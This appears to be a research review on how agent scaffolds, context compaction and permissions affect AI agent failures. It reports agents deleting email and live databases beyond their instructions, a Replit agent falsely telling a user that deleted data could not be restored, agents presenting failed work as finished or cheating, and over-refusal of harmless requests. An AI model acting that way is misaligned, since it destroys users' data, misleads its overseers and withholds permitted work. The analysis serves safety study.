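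At the higher limits, compaction often had little to do. On SWE-bench Verified, half the full-history runs with GPT never exceeded 18,000 tokens. The harder test was to compact after every single action, so that the model always worked from a summary:

| Model and benchmark | Full history | Compaction after every action | Failures, compacted ÷ full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 70.2% | 0.99 |
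| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2% | 51.8% | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 82.4% | 1.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.6% | 84.3% | 1.27 |

The 1.27 comes from only three tasks out of 89, so it could easily be luck. Still, the models did strikingly well with almost no history. Programming tasks may make this unusually easy, because an agent's work stays in the files it edits, where it can reread it. Belcak and colleagues describe a task where compaction has to fail, in which an agent watches a series of coin tosses and must later report whichever one it is asked about. A summary of fixed length can't hold an unlimited series, so the agent would need a stored record to consult.

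Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used much longer tasks, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from its documentation. In OpenCode, they triggered compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on paper reproduction at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 and above.

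No other method beat ordinary summaries, and some did worse with particular models. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on paper reproduction fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 was unaffected. These scores are imprecise because they come from two runs on each of three papers.

For a strong model with a large window, context management usually affects mainly cost, and that effect depends on the prompt cache. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but only if everything before it in the context is also unchanged. A scaffold that edits an early tool output therefore loses the discount on everything after it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that one job cost $0.08 per run in Pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, with the same model and provider. Most of the gap came from differences in how much of the input was read from the cache.

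### Instructions that disappear

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her email after she told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. She described watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox" (Fortune, 2026). According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the set-up had worked on a small test inbox. Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. She was not certain of the cause, because she had also tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" and thought she might have missed one.

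The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete them. The case rests on Yue's own account, so compaction is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The agent had to suggest emails to delete from an inbox, but not delete any until the user told it to. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold summarised it, and the user sent a message such as "continue". The agent never deleted emails without permission before this compaction, but it did in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards.

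The summary omitted the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary included it (8 percent).

When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still made unauthorised deletions in 13 sessions. Some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, so the repeated instruction contradicted the task in the summary.

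Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. Each agent received a rule, did some harmless work and then got a request for something the rule forbade. With the rule still in context, no agent broke it. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30 percent of cases, compared with 47 percent for agents that had never seen the rule. A single summary therefore removed almost two thirds of the rule's effect. These rates apply only when a user asks for something forbidden. The experiment also used very short summaries, and longer ones kept the rules more often.

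The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. With summaries by GLM-5.1, agents broke rules in 7 to 13 percent of cases, whichever of three models they used. With summaries by DeepSeek-V4, they broke rules in 33 to 93 percent. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 53 percent of cases when it worked from DeepSeek-V4's summaries. A scaffold that uses a cheaper model to write summaries could therefore become less safe without any change to the agent's main model.

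#### Which instructions survive

Wang and colleagues planted instructions in long histories, mostly of about 100,000 tokens, and found that summaries kept an average of 17 percent of them. But Salle and colleagues found that compaction kept 81 percent of users' instructions in 44 real programming sessions. Part of the difference probably comes from how Wang and colleagues built their test. Most of their summarisers were small or mid-sized open models, and many histories joined unrelated conversations, where an old instruction can easily look irrelevant. Programmers' instructions also often describe the product itself, and the agent needs that information to continue the work.

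In the real sessions, summaries lost 6 percent of instructions about which features to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. If a user says "add a search box" and "don't touch the payment code", the summary is much more likely to omit the second instruction.

Instructions can also disappear with repeated compaction. One of Salle and colleagues' tasks came with three rules against cheating. On average, 0.9 of them were missing after the first compaction, 1.9 after the tenth and 2.7 after the thirtieth, even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints to be kept. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7, so a single loss rate for all models would be misleading. A missing rule does not guarantee a violation. When agents cheated in these experiments, they started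 before the first compaction, so lost rules can't have been the original cause.

Whether an instruction survives compaction can depend on where it appears. Chen found that compaction caused no violations when a rule was in the system prompt, which scaffolds normally copy unchanged. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule was in a user message and by 45 when it came from stored memory. Scaffolds that always keep the original task word for word, like those in most of the pass-rate experiments above, protect rules in the task but not instructions that the user adds later.

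#### Keeping instructions out of the summary

The most effective remedy is to store instructions separately and add them back after each compaction. In Chen's experiment, this took about 47 tokens and reduced violations from 30 percent to zero. However, the rule had already been identified for the scaffold, while a real user's instructions are scattered through a conversation and would have to be found first.

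Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any lasting instructions to a list. The list kept 90 to 95 percent of them. With the list, agents chose the permitted option in 93 to 96 percent of two-option test questions, up from about 54 percent without it, which is close to guessing. A limit that the scaffold enforces outside the model, such as a block on deleting email, would still work even if the list missed an instruction.

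### What agents do with stored notes

Storing everything is of little use if the agent never looks it up. In the study of four models, agents never used the tool for recalling hidden outputs in 36 of 64 combinations of model, benchmark, window and method. Adding the tool to plain hiding improved the pass rate in 15 comparisons, lowered it in 14 and left it unchanged in 3. Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This didn't help on any of the three benchmarks, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on paper reproduction dropped from 0.38 to about 0.24.

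Notes work better when the scaffold adds them to the model's context. The four-model study also tested a written plan that the agent could update and that the scaffold included in the context at every step. With the plan, the weakest model, Nemotron-3 30B, passed 25.2 percent of SWE-bench tasks instead of 13.6 percent, mainly because it no longer quit before editing anything. For the two strongest models, the plan cut costs by about 30 percent and changed pass rates by 2 points or less.

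Belcak and colleagues saw large gains when they put long input documents in files and let the agent read parts of them, instead of loading everything into the context. Across seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by −0.4 to +40 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and rose by 1 to 31 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent knew from the start that it had to search the files, whereas an agent with a shortened history may not know that anything is missing.

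There is much less evidence on stale or wrong entries in memory. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) warns that stored memory can preserve false information and that one agent can pass an error to the next, but does not measure how often either happens. *ContextBench*, a set of four tasks in *Context Language Models* (2026), grades whether agents keep, update or store information correctly when the input exceeds the context window. It gives them detailed instructions for managing their context, so it measures what a scaffold makes possible more than what agents do unprompted.

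The inbox experiment comes closest to measuring the harm. A summary that says the user wants emails deleted is a wrong memory entry, and no error message gave the agent a reason to doubt it. A note that was correct when the agent wrote it can mislead in the same way once the facts change.

A scaffold can catch some outdated information by comparing it with its source. The scaffold in the four-model study records a fingerprint of each file the agent reads and, before the agent edits the file, checks whether it has changed. But a note that a customer prefers refunds by bank transfer has no source to compare it with, so the agent would have to ask.

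## How scaffolds change the kind of failure

A model can fail equally often in two scaffolds and still make different mistakes in each. In one experiment, GLM-5.2 failed about two thirds of its tasks in both scaffolds. With one scaffold it usually acted before checking the facts, and with the other it often didn't act at all. Shifts this large seem unusual. Most models kept making similar kinds of mistakes when the scaffold changed, and some apparent shifts come from how researchers label or score failures.

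### Acting too early or not at all

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeActBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents check the facts before they change anything. It has 656 cases from six fields, including customer service, healthcare and smart-home control. In 86 cases the agent only judges a proposed action, and in the other 570 it has to investigate with tools.

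For example, before refunding a duplicate charge, C2, the agent must look up C2 and establish that it is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and how much it was. Looking up charge C1 doesn't count, even if the two amounts are identical. An agent that skips these steps fails the case even if the refund is correct.

The team ran five models in two scaffolds each. One was the scaffold associated with the model's own family, such as ZCode for GLM-5.2, and the other was a plain loop built in the testing software Inspect. Each model–scaffold pair attempted every case three times. On the 131 cases that call for exactly one action, GLM-5.2 had these results:

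| Outcome | ZCode | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Acted before completing the required checks | 66% | 29% |
| Never acted | 1% | 37% |
| Completed the checks, then acted wrongly | 1% | 2% |
| All failures | 68% | 69% |

The totals match only on these cases. Across all 570 interactive cases, GLM-5.2's success rate was 6.8 percentage points lower in ZCode (95 percent interval: 2.5 to 11.2).

The two kinds of mistake in ZCode may have the same cause. In 175 cases, the correct response was to investigate and then change nothing. GLM-5.2 stopped before finishing the investigation in 63 percent of these runs in ZCode and 49 percent in Inspect. In ZCode, it checked too little on both kinds of task, so it acted too early on one and stopped too early on the other. The scaffolds differ in many ways, and the experiment doesn't show which difference is responsible.

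No other model's errors shifted this much. When Claude Opus 5 acted in single-action runs, it did so too early 39 percent of the time in Claude Code and 43 percent of the time in Inspect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted too early about equally often in both scaffolds. But when it completed the checks before acting, its actions were always correct in its own scaffold and only 83 percent correct in Inspect.

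An agent can also solve different cases in two scaffolds even when its overall success rates are similar. Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded only 2.8 percentage points more often in Qwen Code than in Inspect, a gap that could be due to chance. Lin and colleagues counted a case as solved if at least two of the three attempts succeeded. By that measure, the model solved 134 of the 570 cases in only one scaffold, 75 in Qwen Code and 59 in Inspect, though some of these differences are due to luck.

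### Giving up, running out of time and wrong answers

A comparison of scaffolds' error profiles has to use the same model throughout. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that earlier studies of agents' behaviour often ran different models in different agents, so they could not separate the model's influence from the scaffold's.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* avoids this problem by running two models in the same three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rates in the three scaffolds were within 8 points of one another. The table shows how the unsuccessful runs ended, with Qwen 3.6 Plus first in each cell and MiniMax M2.5 second.

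| How the run ended | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped without declaring the task finished | 20, 15 | 15, 16 | 3, 1 |
| The agent declared the task finished, but the tests failed | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 6, 8 |
| It reached the 15-minute limit | 3, 7 | 5, 10 | 5, 6 |
| It reached the limit of 40 turns | 1, 8 | no limit | 6, 6 |
| It crashed or never started | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 5, 8 |

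The contrast between OpenHands and the other two scaffolds appears with both models. The paper interprets it as a difference in honesty, in which agents in Goose admit that they are stuck while agents in OpenHands present wrong solutions as finished. If so, a supervisor would need to check OpenHands agents' work more carefully.

The labels are weak evidence for that interpretation. A run counts as "declared finished" only if the agent sent an explicit finish signal, but an ordinary last message, which ends the run in many scaffolds, could also falsely claim success. Combining the first two rows avoids this problem. With those rows combined, the agent ended the run itself with the task failed in 35 of 100 runs in Goose, 31 in OpenCode and 18 in OpenHands. The remaining difference is in how often agents quit, and it doesn't show whether they were honest about it.

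*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between no answer and a wrong answer more clearly. It sorts 56 failures by cause, from agents tested on a corrected, 39-task version of CORE-Bench Hard. All 20 failures with OpenCode were timeouts, abandoned attempts or software that the agent could not install. With CORE-Agent, a scaffold designed for the benchmark, 21 of the 26 failures came from wrong calculations, rounding errors or unreliable substitutes for running the code.

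In one of these runs, GPT-5.4 found the data folder empty because some file links were broken. It searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a figure from a different experimental condition. In Codex and OpenCode, the same model got the original program to run and found the right answer. A researcher might publish a wrong result like this one, but would notice immediately if the result were missing.

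The wrong answers may be typical only of GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent, rather than of the scaffold in general. GPT-5.4 accounted for 19 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures, while Claude Opus 4.6 had none.

Claude Opus 4.5 provides a better match, because it failed 7 of the 39 tasks in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode. The outcomes differed on 12 tasks, so only one task defeated it in both. If failures in the two scaffolds were completely unrelated, the expected number of differing outcomes would be

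2 × 7 × 32 / 39 ≈ 11.5

Knowing that the model failed a task in one scaffold was therefore almost no help in predicting whether it would fail that task in the other. But with only one run in each, this could come from ordinary variation between runs as well as from the scaffolds.

Scaffolds may also change how a failure ends without changing how it begins. For example, an agent that runs out of turns and one that submits a wrong answer may both have started from the same false assumption. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models in three scaffolds. In all 21 model–scaffold pairs, the most common root cause was an epistemic error, meaning a mistake in how the agent used information. Half of the runs contained the decisive error by step 7, but it usually wasn't visible until around step 16. However, the models date from 2025, and the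 category of epistemic errors covers many different mistakes.

### Breaking code that already worked

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave agents chains of 20 requests on the same project, whereas most programming benchmarks give an agent one request and grade the result. Each request starts a new conversation, so the agent sees the code it wrote earlier but doesn't remember writing it. After every request, hidden tests check the new feature and all the earlier ones, which distinguishes failing to deliver a new feature from breaking something that worked.

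The main experiment used the command-line scaffold Mini-SWE-Agent. For 58 of the 280 chains, the researchers also ran four models in three scaffolds with more tools. The table shows the number of chains in which the agent broke at least one test that had passed.

| Model | Mini-SWE-Agent | Pi | OpenHands | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 | 27 | 23 | 25 |
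| Kimi K3 | 26 | 26 | 29 | 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 15 | 21 | 27 | 36 |

GLM-5.3-Flash broke working code in 26 percent of chains in Mini-SWE-Agent and in 36 to 62 percent in the other scaffolds. This effect depends on both the model and the scaffold, although Cuadron and Gupta call it a property of the model because the other three models' rates barely changed. The additional tools are one possible cause, but the scaffolds also differ in their instructions and context management. Each chain was attempted only once, so the increase in Pi could be due to chance, but the increase in Codex is too large for chance to explain.

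GLM-5.3-Flash also completed fewer chains in Codex (15) than in Mini-SWE-Agent (32). Its overall failure rate was 1.7 times as high in Codex, but its rate of chains with broken code was 2.4 times as high. A risk model that used only the overall ratio would underestimate the increase in damage to existing code.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern in Pi, where it completed 9 fewer chains than in Mini-SWE-Agent but broke code in the same number. Pi's lack of a time limit may explain some of the drop in completed chains, because four Pi chains, across all models, each stalled on a single command.

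Adding a repair attempt to the scaffold left fewer chains incomplete but more with broken code. After each failed request, the researchers told the agent that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. All ten models completed more chains, by 1 to 22 percentage points. The share of chains with broken code also rose for every model, by 3 to 9 points, although only four of those increases were statistically significant. The repair began in a new conversation, so the agent had to work out the code again before changing it.

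More specific feedback led to more repairs but also more broken tests. When the message named the failed tests, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5 percent of its mistakes in one round, compared with 16.8 percent after the bare message. It also broke a protected test in 12.0 percent of these rounds, up from 7.2 percent after the bare message.

### A scaffold that splits up questions

A scaffold can also change how a model scores on safety benchmarks. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, for 60,112 scored evaluations. The questions tested social bias, belief in common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

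| Scaffold | Responses scored as safe | Change from asking directly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Critic, which reviews the first answer | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce, which splits up the question | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

ReAct and the critic each changed the rate of unsafe responses by less than 2 percentage points, a margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce raised the rate from 24.1 to 31.4 percent.

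#### Lost answer options

Most of the questions are multiple choice, and map-reduce handles them in three steps:

1. The model breaks the question into sub-questions.
2. Separate calls to the same model answer the sub-questions. Each call sees only its own sub-question.
3. A final call receives these answers together with the original question and its options, and picks one.

The model usually drops the answer options in the first step. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 had recognisable options when the model began splitting the questions into sub-questions. The options appeared in none of the first sub-questions, 3 of the second and 5 of the third. The model therefore worked on an open-ended question and had to fit its result to the options at the end.

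Gringras tested this explanation by adding the options to every sub-question. Five models answered the same 200 questions about bias and misconceptions each way:

| Model | Safe, asked directly | Safe, map-reduce | Safe, options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
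| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Overall, restoring the options recovered about 60 percent of the loss. The rest of the loss could have come from splitting up the reasoning or from other changes to the prompts.

#### How much of the effect is measurement

The lost options matter because question format affects the score even without a scaffold. On matched questions, models scored 4.8 points higher on bias and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy when they answered in their own words instead of choosing an option. The scoring methods also differ, since software extracts the chosen option while another model grades open answers. A gap between the two scores therefore doesn't show that the model itself became safer.

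With map-reduce, the software could not find an answer in 5.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's multiple-choice responses, compared with 0.3 percent when the model answered directly. Gringras counts these responses as unsafe, and leaving them out reduces Opus's loss from 14.7 to 10.7 points.

The 7.3-point effect applies to anyone who runs these tests through this scaffold. It is much weaker evidence about deployed agents, because their users seldom provide a list of options. The same design could still lose other information that users provide, such as a condition attached to a request.

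#### Opposite effects on sycophancy

Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score across the five models tested by only 0.4 points, but this average combines large effects in opposite directions. Compared with asking directly, map-reduce lowered the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion by 16.8 points, from 49.0 to 32.2 percent. It raised Llama 4's rate by 18.8 points, from 11.0 to 29.8 percent. Neither the average nor the result for one of these models would predict the result for the other.

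These questions describe a user's politics, values or opinions and then ask what the model thinks. When the model splits up such a question, it may or may not copy the description into the sub-questions:

| Model | Questions where the description was copied | Resisted, copied | Resisted, not copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 18.7% | 46.0% |
| Llama 4 | 26% | 12.4% | 35.8% |

Opus copied the description about twice as often. When it left the description out, it resisted agreeing almost as often as when asked directly. Llama usually left the description out, which may have removed much of the pressure to agree. This could plausibly explain the opposite effects, but models may also copy the description on the questions where they are most inclined to agree anyway.

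#### A critic that makes models too cautious

The critic barely changed the overall score, but it changed the errors on the bias benchmark. For some of the benchmark's questions, the passage doesn't contain the answer and the right response is to say so, but a biased model guesses based on a stereotype. The remaining questions can be answered from the passage.

With the critic, the models guessed slightly less often on the unanswerable questions, and accuracy rose from 96.8 to 98.6 percent. But they failed to give the correct answer far more often on the answerable ones, where accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 percent.

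The critic's instructions probably matter more than the extra review step. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras varied the wording of a review chain while keeping the number of model calls the same. A neutral review changed accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. An aggressive instruction to look for bias lowered accuracy for all six, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. Overall, the models replied "unknown" to 9.4 percent of answerable questions without a review and 31.6 percent with the aggressive one.

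### How researchers label failures

An error profile is only as good as its labels, and these studies assign them in three ways.

**Fixed rules.** SafeActBench uses software that compares each run with a list of required checks. When Lin and colleagues had people review 300 actions from real runs, they found that the software had misjudged whether the evidence supported the action in only five. An error rate this low can't explain GLM-5.2's 37-point shift in early actions. Rules can also cause less obvious errors. The rules in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* check for a crash or timeout before checking whether the task passed, which is probably why the paper reports 139 passes in its pass rates but only 133 in its breakdown of outcomes.

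In Cuadron and Gupta's study, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol sorted 4,787 failed requests into 17 categories, and a second model reran the 1,733 cases that GPT could not resolve. Nobody relabelled the results to check them, and the researchers call them only indicative. The figures for broken code come from the hidden tests, so they don't depend on these labels. A model also assigned the causes of failure in Nadgir and colleagues' study.

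**People.** For Zhao and colleagues, a model drafted the labels and two people reviewed each failed run. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 90 percent of runs and chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, kappa is 0.8. Zhao and colleagues report high values, from 0.78 to 0.94. But both people started from the same draft, so some of their agreement may come from accepting the same suggestions.

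Labels are also more reliable for some behaviours than others. When a second model rescored 200 responses from Gringras's study, its agreement with the main grader (kappa) was above 0.9 for bias and misconceptions, 0.78 for sycophancy and only 0.49 for refusals. A simpler method that searched for typical refusal phrases had a kappa of just 0.35 with the main grader. Using it would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

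Random labelling errors usually make a difference between scaffolds look smaller. Suppose a labeller recognises a fraction s of the real cases of some error and wrongly applies the label to a fraction f of the other runs. Then

measured difference = (s − f) × true difference

If s is 0.9 and f is 0.1, a true difference of 20 points appears as 16 points. This holds only if s and f are the same for both scaffolds. If only one scaffold has an explicit finish signal, the same rule may detect false claims of success in only one of them, and the labels could then show a difference that doesn't exist.

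### When some failures do more harm

A change in the error profile affects the risk only if some failures do more harm than others. The table illustrates this with GLM-5.2's results. It multiplies the share of each type of error by a severity, using the lowest and highest values on Rabanser and colleagues' scale, and ignores the few other failures.

| Which error is worse | Severity of acting too early | Severity of not acting | Risk in ZCode | Risk in Inspect |
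|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting too early, as with a large payment | 1 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Not acting, as with a stolen bank card | 0.25 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.44 |

The failure rates are almost identical, but ZCode's risk is 1.7 times Inspect's in the first case and 0.4 times Inspect's in the second. Switching from ZCode to Inspect prevents about 37 early actions per 100 tasks but adds 36 failures to act. The safer scaffold is therefore the one that makes the more harmful error less often.

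An overall score can improve while the more dangerous error becomes more common. Map-reduce raised the average score on Gringras's refusal questions by 8.4 points, partly because some models refused fewer harmless requests. GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 57.1 percent of them when asked directly and 37.1 percent with map-reduce. But Llama 4 refused 94.4 percent of the harmful requests when asked directly and only 83.2 percent with map-reduce. The benchmark has 375 harmless requests and 125 harmful ones, so the rate of the less dangerous error has three times the weight in the score.

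A failure rate likewise counts a fabrication after a tool fault the same as an honest failure.

A label also doesn't show how much harm an error did. The calculation for GLM-5.2 treats every early action as harmful, but an agent that skipped the checks could still have taken the correct action in any of those 131 cases. The 175 cases where the agent should have changed nothing are a better test of wrongful actions. In these cases, premature stops account for nearly all of GLM-5.2's failures. The other failures, which include every wrongful action, occurred in only 3 percent of runs in ZCode and 7 percent in Inspect.

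But its early actions are not always safe. When Lin and colleagues removed a decisive record from 43 of the single-action cases, GLM-5.2 in ZCode still acted in 20. To estimate the risk for refunds, a company would also need to know how many requests the agent should refuse and how often the evidence the agent needs is missing.

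## Permissions and the size of the damage: evidence from deployed systems

The harm a mistake does depends largely on what the agent can reach. In three well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, an agent deleted a company's live database, and narrower permissions or a delay before deletion would probably have prevented the loss. Reports like these can't show how often agents make such mistakes. One common safeguard, asking a person to approve each action, has been measured better. In an experiment with 1,053 people, participants stopped only 14 percent of clearly dangerous commands.

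### One delete command, four outcomes

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and the blast radius, which is the most damage one mistaken action could do given the agent's permissions. Anthropic argues that better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the blast radius keeps growing because people give agents more access.

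Suppose a shop asks its agent to remove some test orders from a database, and the agent mistakenly sends a command that deletes every order. The shop takes 1,000 orders a day, spread evenly, and backs up the database at 2 a.m. The mistake happens at 11 p.m.

| What the agent can reach | What the command does | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| The live database, read-only | Nothing, because the database rejects it | Nothing |
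| A test copy | Empties the copy | The time it takes to make a new copy |
| The live database, but not the backups | Deletes all live orders | 875 orders since the last backup, and sales during the repair |
| The live database and the backups | Deletes both | Every order on record, unless the hosting company has another copy |

The agent makes the same mistake in every row, so a test that graded its commands would give all four set-ups the same failure rate. A model that made this mistake half as often would halve the expected loss, but if the agent were moved from the last row to the second, the shop would lose a little of an engineer's time instead of its whole order history. The severity scale that Rabanser and colleagues use, from 0.25 to 1, is too narrow for differences this large.

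### Settings that limit the damage

The most direct way to limit damage is to give the agent access only to what its task requires. The hosting company Railway issues access tokens (passwords for software) that cover a whole account, one workspace or one project. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, can open a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Read-only access prevents deletions, but the agent could still disclose what it reads.

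A sandbox isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks network access by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent can still damage a project folder it is allowed to change. As with Codex, the sandbox doesn't cover every tool. Claude Code's own file tools and any MCP servers run outside it.

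Limiting which outside addresses an agent can contact makes it harder for the agent to leak data or download something it shouldn't use. These network limits work less well if an approved address offers many functions, because the agent can use all of them.

Approval prompts pause the agent until a person accepts or rejects an action. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes Claude Code's original design, in which the agent could read files freely but had to ask before changing anything or running most commands. A prompt can lower the chance that a mistaken command runs, but if the person approves the command, it does as much damage as it would have without the prompt.

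Making actions reversible does not prevent an agent's mistakes, but it gives people time to undo them. A hosting company can hold deleted data for two days before erasing it, or collect an agent's changes for review before they take effect.

A written instruction such as "don't delete anything" is much weaker than any of these limits. The model may ignore it, or compaction may remove it, as Summer Yue suspected happened with her inbox.

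### Three deleted databases

The affected users described the first two cases below in their own words, and the hosting company published a statement on the third.

| Case | What the agent could reach | What it deleted | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | One database that served both development and the live app | 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles | The user restored the data |
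| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | The site's whole cloud infrastructure, including automatic backups | The database with 2.5 years of coursework, the servers, the network and the visible backups | Amazon restored a backup after 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Everything in the hosting account | The live database and its backups | The hosting company recovered the data |

Replit sells an agent that builds software from a user's descriptions. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. Lemkin had warned it eleven times in capital letters to change nothing, but Replit had no way to enforce such a freeze. He also hadn't realised that the development and live versions of the app shared one database.

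Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then wrongly told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data. If he had believed it, a reversible loss could have become permanent. The Stack quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, saying that users could restore a whole project with one click. Replit responded by separating the two databases. According to its current documentation, changes made during development no longer directly modify live data.

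**DataTalks.Club** is an education site run by Alexey Grigorev. In Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he explains that he managed its infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services. Terraform keeps a state file that lists what exists. Grigorev had changed computers and left the file behind, so Terraform began to create everything again. The deletion then happened in four steps:

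1. Grigorev stopped Terraform and asked Claude Code to delete the duplicates.
2. He copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of services.
3. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live system.
4. It ran Terraform's command to destroy everything in the file. Grigorev saw this coming and did not stop it, because he thought the file listed only duplicates.

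Claude had earlier advised Grigorev to keep a new project separate from this infrastructure, but he combined them to save $5 to $10 a month. Fortune (2026) likewise traces the deletion to a set-up mistake on the new laptop. After the deletion, Grigorev stopped letting agents run Terraform, turned on deletion protection and put backups where Terraform couldn't delete them. He also set up a daily test that restores a backup and checks that the database works.

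PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database and backups in nine seconds with a single request. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's version of events, in which the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and used a token, stored on the user's computer, that gave it access to the entire account.

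Before the incident, Railway's website, which was designed for people, held deleted data for 48 hours so that users could change their minds. The agent used Railway's programming interface, which deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface.

That interface was also dangerous without an agent. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum that doesn't mention an agent, a customer reported deleting the wrong live data through the same type of request on 13 April 2026. In a parallel thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

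#### A dispute over the cause

Amazon makes a similar argument about an outage in December 2025. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from unnamed employees. They said that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, which interrupted one service in parts of mainland China for 13 hours. Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended.

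Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It says the outage affected only a tool for viewing cloud costs in one of its 39 regions. It has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

The two accounts differ on whether the AI was to blame, but in both the permissions were excessive. In a risk estimate, Kiro's alleged choice would affect how often a destructive command occurs, and the permissions would affect what that command can do. Amazon didn't say in its statement who or what issued the command, so the statement can't show whether a human operator would have made the same mistake.

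#### Losses without a full recovery

Deleted data cannot always be recovered. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server erased a finished season and months of work. Both are news reports, with weaker evidence than the three cases above.

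### What incident reports leave out

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times people used agents under similar conditions. The rate would be about 1 in 5,000 if the cases came from a million sessions, but about 1 in 5 million if they came from a billion.

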